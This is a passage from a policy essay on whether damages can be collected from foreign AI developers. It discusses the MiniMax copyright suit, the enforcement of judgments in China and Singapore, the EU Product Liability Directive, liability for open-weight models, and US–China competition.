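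The studios' first obstacle was serving the defendants. On December 19, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the studios filed it. They replied that courts don't enforce this deadline for foreign defendants, and that specialists had told them service in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months (Levy, 2025, *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*).

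On May 22, 2026, Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the claims. He wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). The defendants include a Shanghai company and a Singapore company that, in the words of the order, "operates at the direction and under the control of MiniMax" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026)).

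The Shanghai company had applied to register MINIMAX as an American trademark. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the judge accepted this, at least at this early stage, as enough of a tie to the United States to establish jurisdiction. A company that wants to build a brand in the United States can hardly avoid such ties, but a group that posts an unbranded model anonymously can.

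Kastner, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Back in Court* that by June the two sides were heading toward discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published in late August, describes the company's infringement cases as ongoing. MiniMax had set no money aside for them because it couldn't predict the outcome.

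MiniMax could easily pay the statutory damages, which could reach $75 million for the about 500 films and shows listed in the complaint. It held $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and raised roughly $2 billion more in July. The case therefore tests whether American courts can reach a Chinese developer, but the damages are too small to test whether they can ruin one. Anthropic, by contrast, faced a possible $72.4 billion in damages over pirated books.

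Refusing to pay would also put MiniMax's American revenue at risk. In the first half of 2026, it earned $70.8 million, or 61% of its revenue, outside mainland China. Its accounts don't list American revenue separately. If Americans provided half of that $70.8 million, the maximum award would equal about a year's worth of American revenue. But MiniMax was spending far more than it earned, so giving up that revenue might not cost it much profit in the short run.

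A judge could also order MiniMax to stop offering Hailuo to Americans. That order would not affect copies of MiniMax's newer video model, H3, which it released with open weights shortly after June.

### Whether foreign courts would collect

If MiniMax lost and refused to pay, the studios could ask courts in Singapore or Hong Kong to enforce the judgment. Those courts can enforce a foreign money judgment without a treaty, but generally only if the defendant was present in the country that issued it or submitted to that country's courts. A trademark application probably wouldn't count as presence. Fighting the case on its merits could count as submission, which gives some foreign developers a reason not to appear in court at all.

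Mainland China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments. Its courts can still enforce an American judgment on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that American courts enforce Chinese judgments. A court in Wuhan was the first to do this, in 2017, for a California award of about $150,000, because a federal court in California had enforced a Chinese judgment in 2009. A Shanghai court followed in 2018. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court has made reciprocity easier to show since 2022.

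The same guidance doesn't cover intellectual property cases, so the studios would have no clear way to collect MiniMax's money in Shanghai. It also lets courts refuse any part of an award that greatly exceeds the claimant's actual loss. If a Chinese developer had run Weil's hypothetical drug trial, a Chinese court might enforce the $10 million in compensation but refuse the $2 billion in punitive damages. Chinese courts can also reject a judgment that conflicts with the public interest, and they might well use that power against a judgment that would bankrupt a leading Chinese developer.

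### Making a local company liable

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes companies liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it through the cloud. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from certain companies inside it.

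| How the foreign model reaches a European | Who else the victim can claim from |
|---|---|
| A European company imports and resells it | The importer |
| A European company sells it under its own brand | That company, as if it were the manufacturer |
| A European start-up substantially modifies and releases it | The start-up, as manufacturer of the modified version |
| A European company builds it into an app | The app maker |
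| The developer sells access directly from abroad | Its official EU representative, if it has one |

The fifth row shows the main gap. For physical goods, the directive also covers companies that store and ship them for a foreign seller, but it defines those services as warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, which don't describe a download. An online marketplace is liable only if it leads buyers to think the product comes from the marketplace or a seller it controls, and then fails to name a liable company or its own supplier within a month. The EU's AI Act separately requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. That representative might be liable under the directive, but it could be a small firm with little money.

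Local liability can raise a foreign developer's costs even if no court can make the developer pay. If a European reseller could pay for the $100 billion accident, it would expect to owe $3 billion for selling the careless firm's model and would want a matching discount. A reseller with only $1 million would expect to lose $30,000. A careless foreign developer would therefore prefer a poor reseller, much as an oil company might prefer a poor shipping contractor.

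The directive also covers fewer harms than the American suits do. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. It covers death, injury, recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so someone whose bank account an AI agent emptied probably couldn't claim. Countries can't cap what a company owes, but the directive provides only for compensation, so an award is less likely to be ruinous than one in the United States.

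The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the date by which EU countries must write them into national law. Many will be late. By September only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the next closest, while France, Ireland and Austria hadn't published drafts (Baird (2026)). In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't use the directive against a company until the national law passes. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that national drafts already differ, for instance on how much evidence companies must disclose, so claimants may try to sue in the most favorable country.

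### Who pays for an open-weight model

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model for others to improve would usually owe nothing. If a company builds that model into a product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

However, the directive does cover products that a business supplies free of charge, and it treats software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it. Giving away a model to attract customers to a paid service could plausibly count as commercial too. The directive also doesn't count "mere source code" as a product and doesn't mention model weights, so courts will have to decide whether a file of weights is more like a program or more like information.

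American law is even less settled. Weil thinks that if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of Meta's open-weight models, Meta could "plausibly be held liable". A website that hosts models would probably argue that federal law protects it from liability for what its users post. The company that runs the model for customers is an easier target. Many states that normally protect retailers from product claims also make an exception when the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though this would help a plaintiff only if the court counted the model as a product.

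These rules make someone pay when there is a business between the model and the victim. They fail when a criminal downloads a model and runs it at home, because the criminal rarely has enough money to cover the damages and the developer may be beyond the courts' reach. Heavy liability could discourage American developers from releasing open weights while Chinese developers continued. But the best open-weight models are already Chinese, and no American developer has paid a large award over an open-weight model. Something other than damages must therefore explain most of the Chinese lead.

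### A local agent or a treaty

The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Hawley and Durbin that would treat AI systems as products, would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can accept court papers. That would have saved the studios months. Because the bill would also create a federal claim, an injured person could probably rely on the developer's ties to the whole country to establish jurisdiction. But the agent needs no assets, so a claimant could win more quickly and still collect nothing. Requiring proof of insurance as well, as ports do with oil tankers, would give claimants a source of payment. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027.

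A treaty in which the United States and China agreed to enforce each other's tort judgments would deal with collection directly. Weil writes that it would "go a long way" but "may not be practically feasible". China would have to let American juries decide what its leading companies owe, and American courts would have to enforce Chinese awards against American developers. The United States signed a general convention on foreign judgments in 2022 but hasn't ratified it. That convention also lets courts refuse punitive damages, so even a similar treaty with China might not extend Weil's scheme there.

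### How much business would move

"Handing the market to China" can mean that American developers relocate, that their customers switch, or that Chinese developers catch up.

Relocation looks like the least likely way for a developer to avoid paying damages. Weil accepts that strict rules in one country could push development into others, but a developer that moved would still be liable for harming Americans. It would avoid paying only if it also kept its property out of American courts' reach, which is difficult for a company with American data centers, shareholders and customers. Moving to China would also cut it off from the best chips.

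Whether customers switch depends largely on price. In the two-firm example, strict liability adds $1 billion to the careful firm's expected costs, which is about 1.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A price rise of that size would send few customers abroad, especially since the most price-sensitive customers can already run a Chinese open-weight model without paying its developer. A ruinous award could lead more customers to switch, because a bankrupt developer might have to cut back its service or stop improving its models.

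There is little evidence that customers switch developers for legal reasons. MiniMax's revenue outside mainland China more than tripled in the year to June 2026, even though the studios' suit was pending for most of that year, so the suit evidently didn't drive away most of its customers. Some businesses, though, seem to prefer a developer they can hold responsible. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to cover certain copyright claims against business customers, presumably because those customers asked for it. A company that runs a downloaded model usually has no such promise and may be the richest defendant available if something goes wrong.

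The risk of Chinese developers catching up deserves more weight, because by late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models available to the public. If liability delayed every American release by a few months and Chinese developers kept their pace, much of that gap could disappear. Bankrupting one American developer would narrow the gap less, as long as its American rivals were nearly as advanced. Chinese developers might also slow down if American developers did, since some train their models partly on the output of American ones.

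Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centers abroad. Losing that computing power could slow Chinese developers more than lawsuits slow American ones, though Chinese chips are improving.

The argument about China also conflicts with the argument about racing. If the prize for coming first is so large that developers won't delay a release to avoid damages, then liability won't make the United States lose its lead either, unless it ruins those developers.

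### The senators' disagreement about China

Senators argued about this at the September 30 hearing on AI agents, though they focused more on safeguards and pauses than on damages. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said, according to Liu.

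Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents "go crazy" in its own economy. He has a point about agents inside China, but Beijing could control those agents and still encourage its companies to build more capable models quickly, which is what worried Peters and Ernst.

Chinese law already places many requirements on AI developers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values" and deal with illegal content. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. In December 2025, regulators proposed requiring providers of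 humanlike chatbots to bring in a person when a user talks about suicide.

Chinese developers can face damages at home too, but the sums have been small, so they have more reason to fear regulators than lawsuits. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. In a case reported in January 2026, a Hangzhou court treated a chatbot as a service rather than a product and dismissed a user's claim over false information because the company wasn't at fault.

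China's 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public on the mainland. A Chinese developer may need official approval to release a chatbot in Shanghai, but these rules don't require approval to offer the same model only to Americans.
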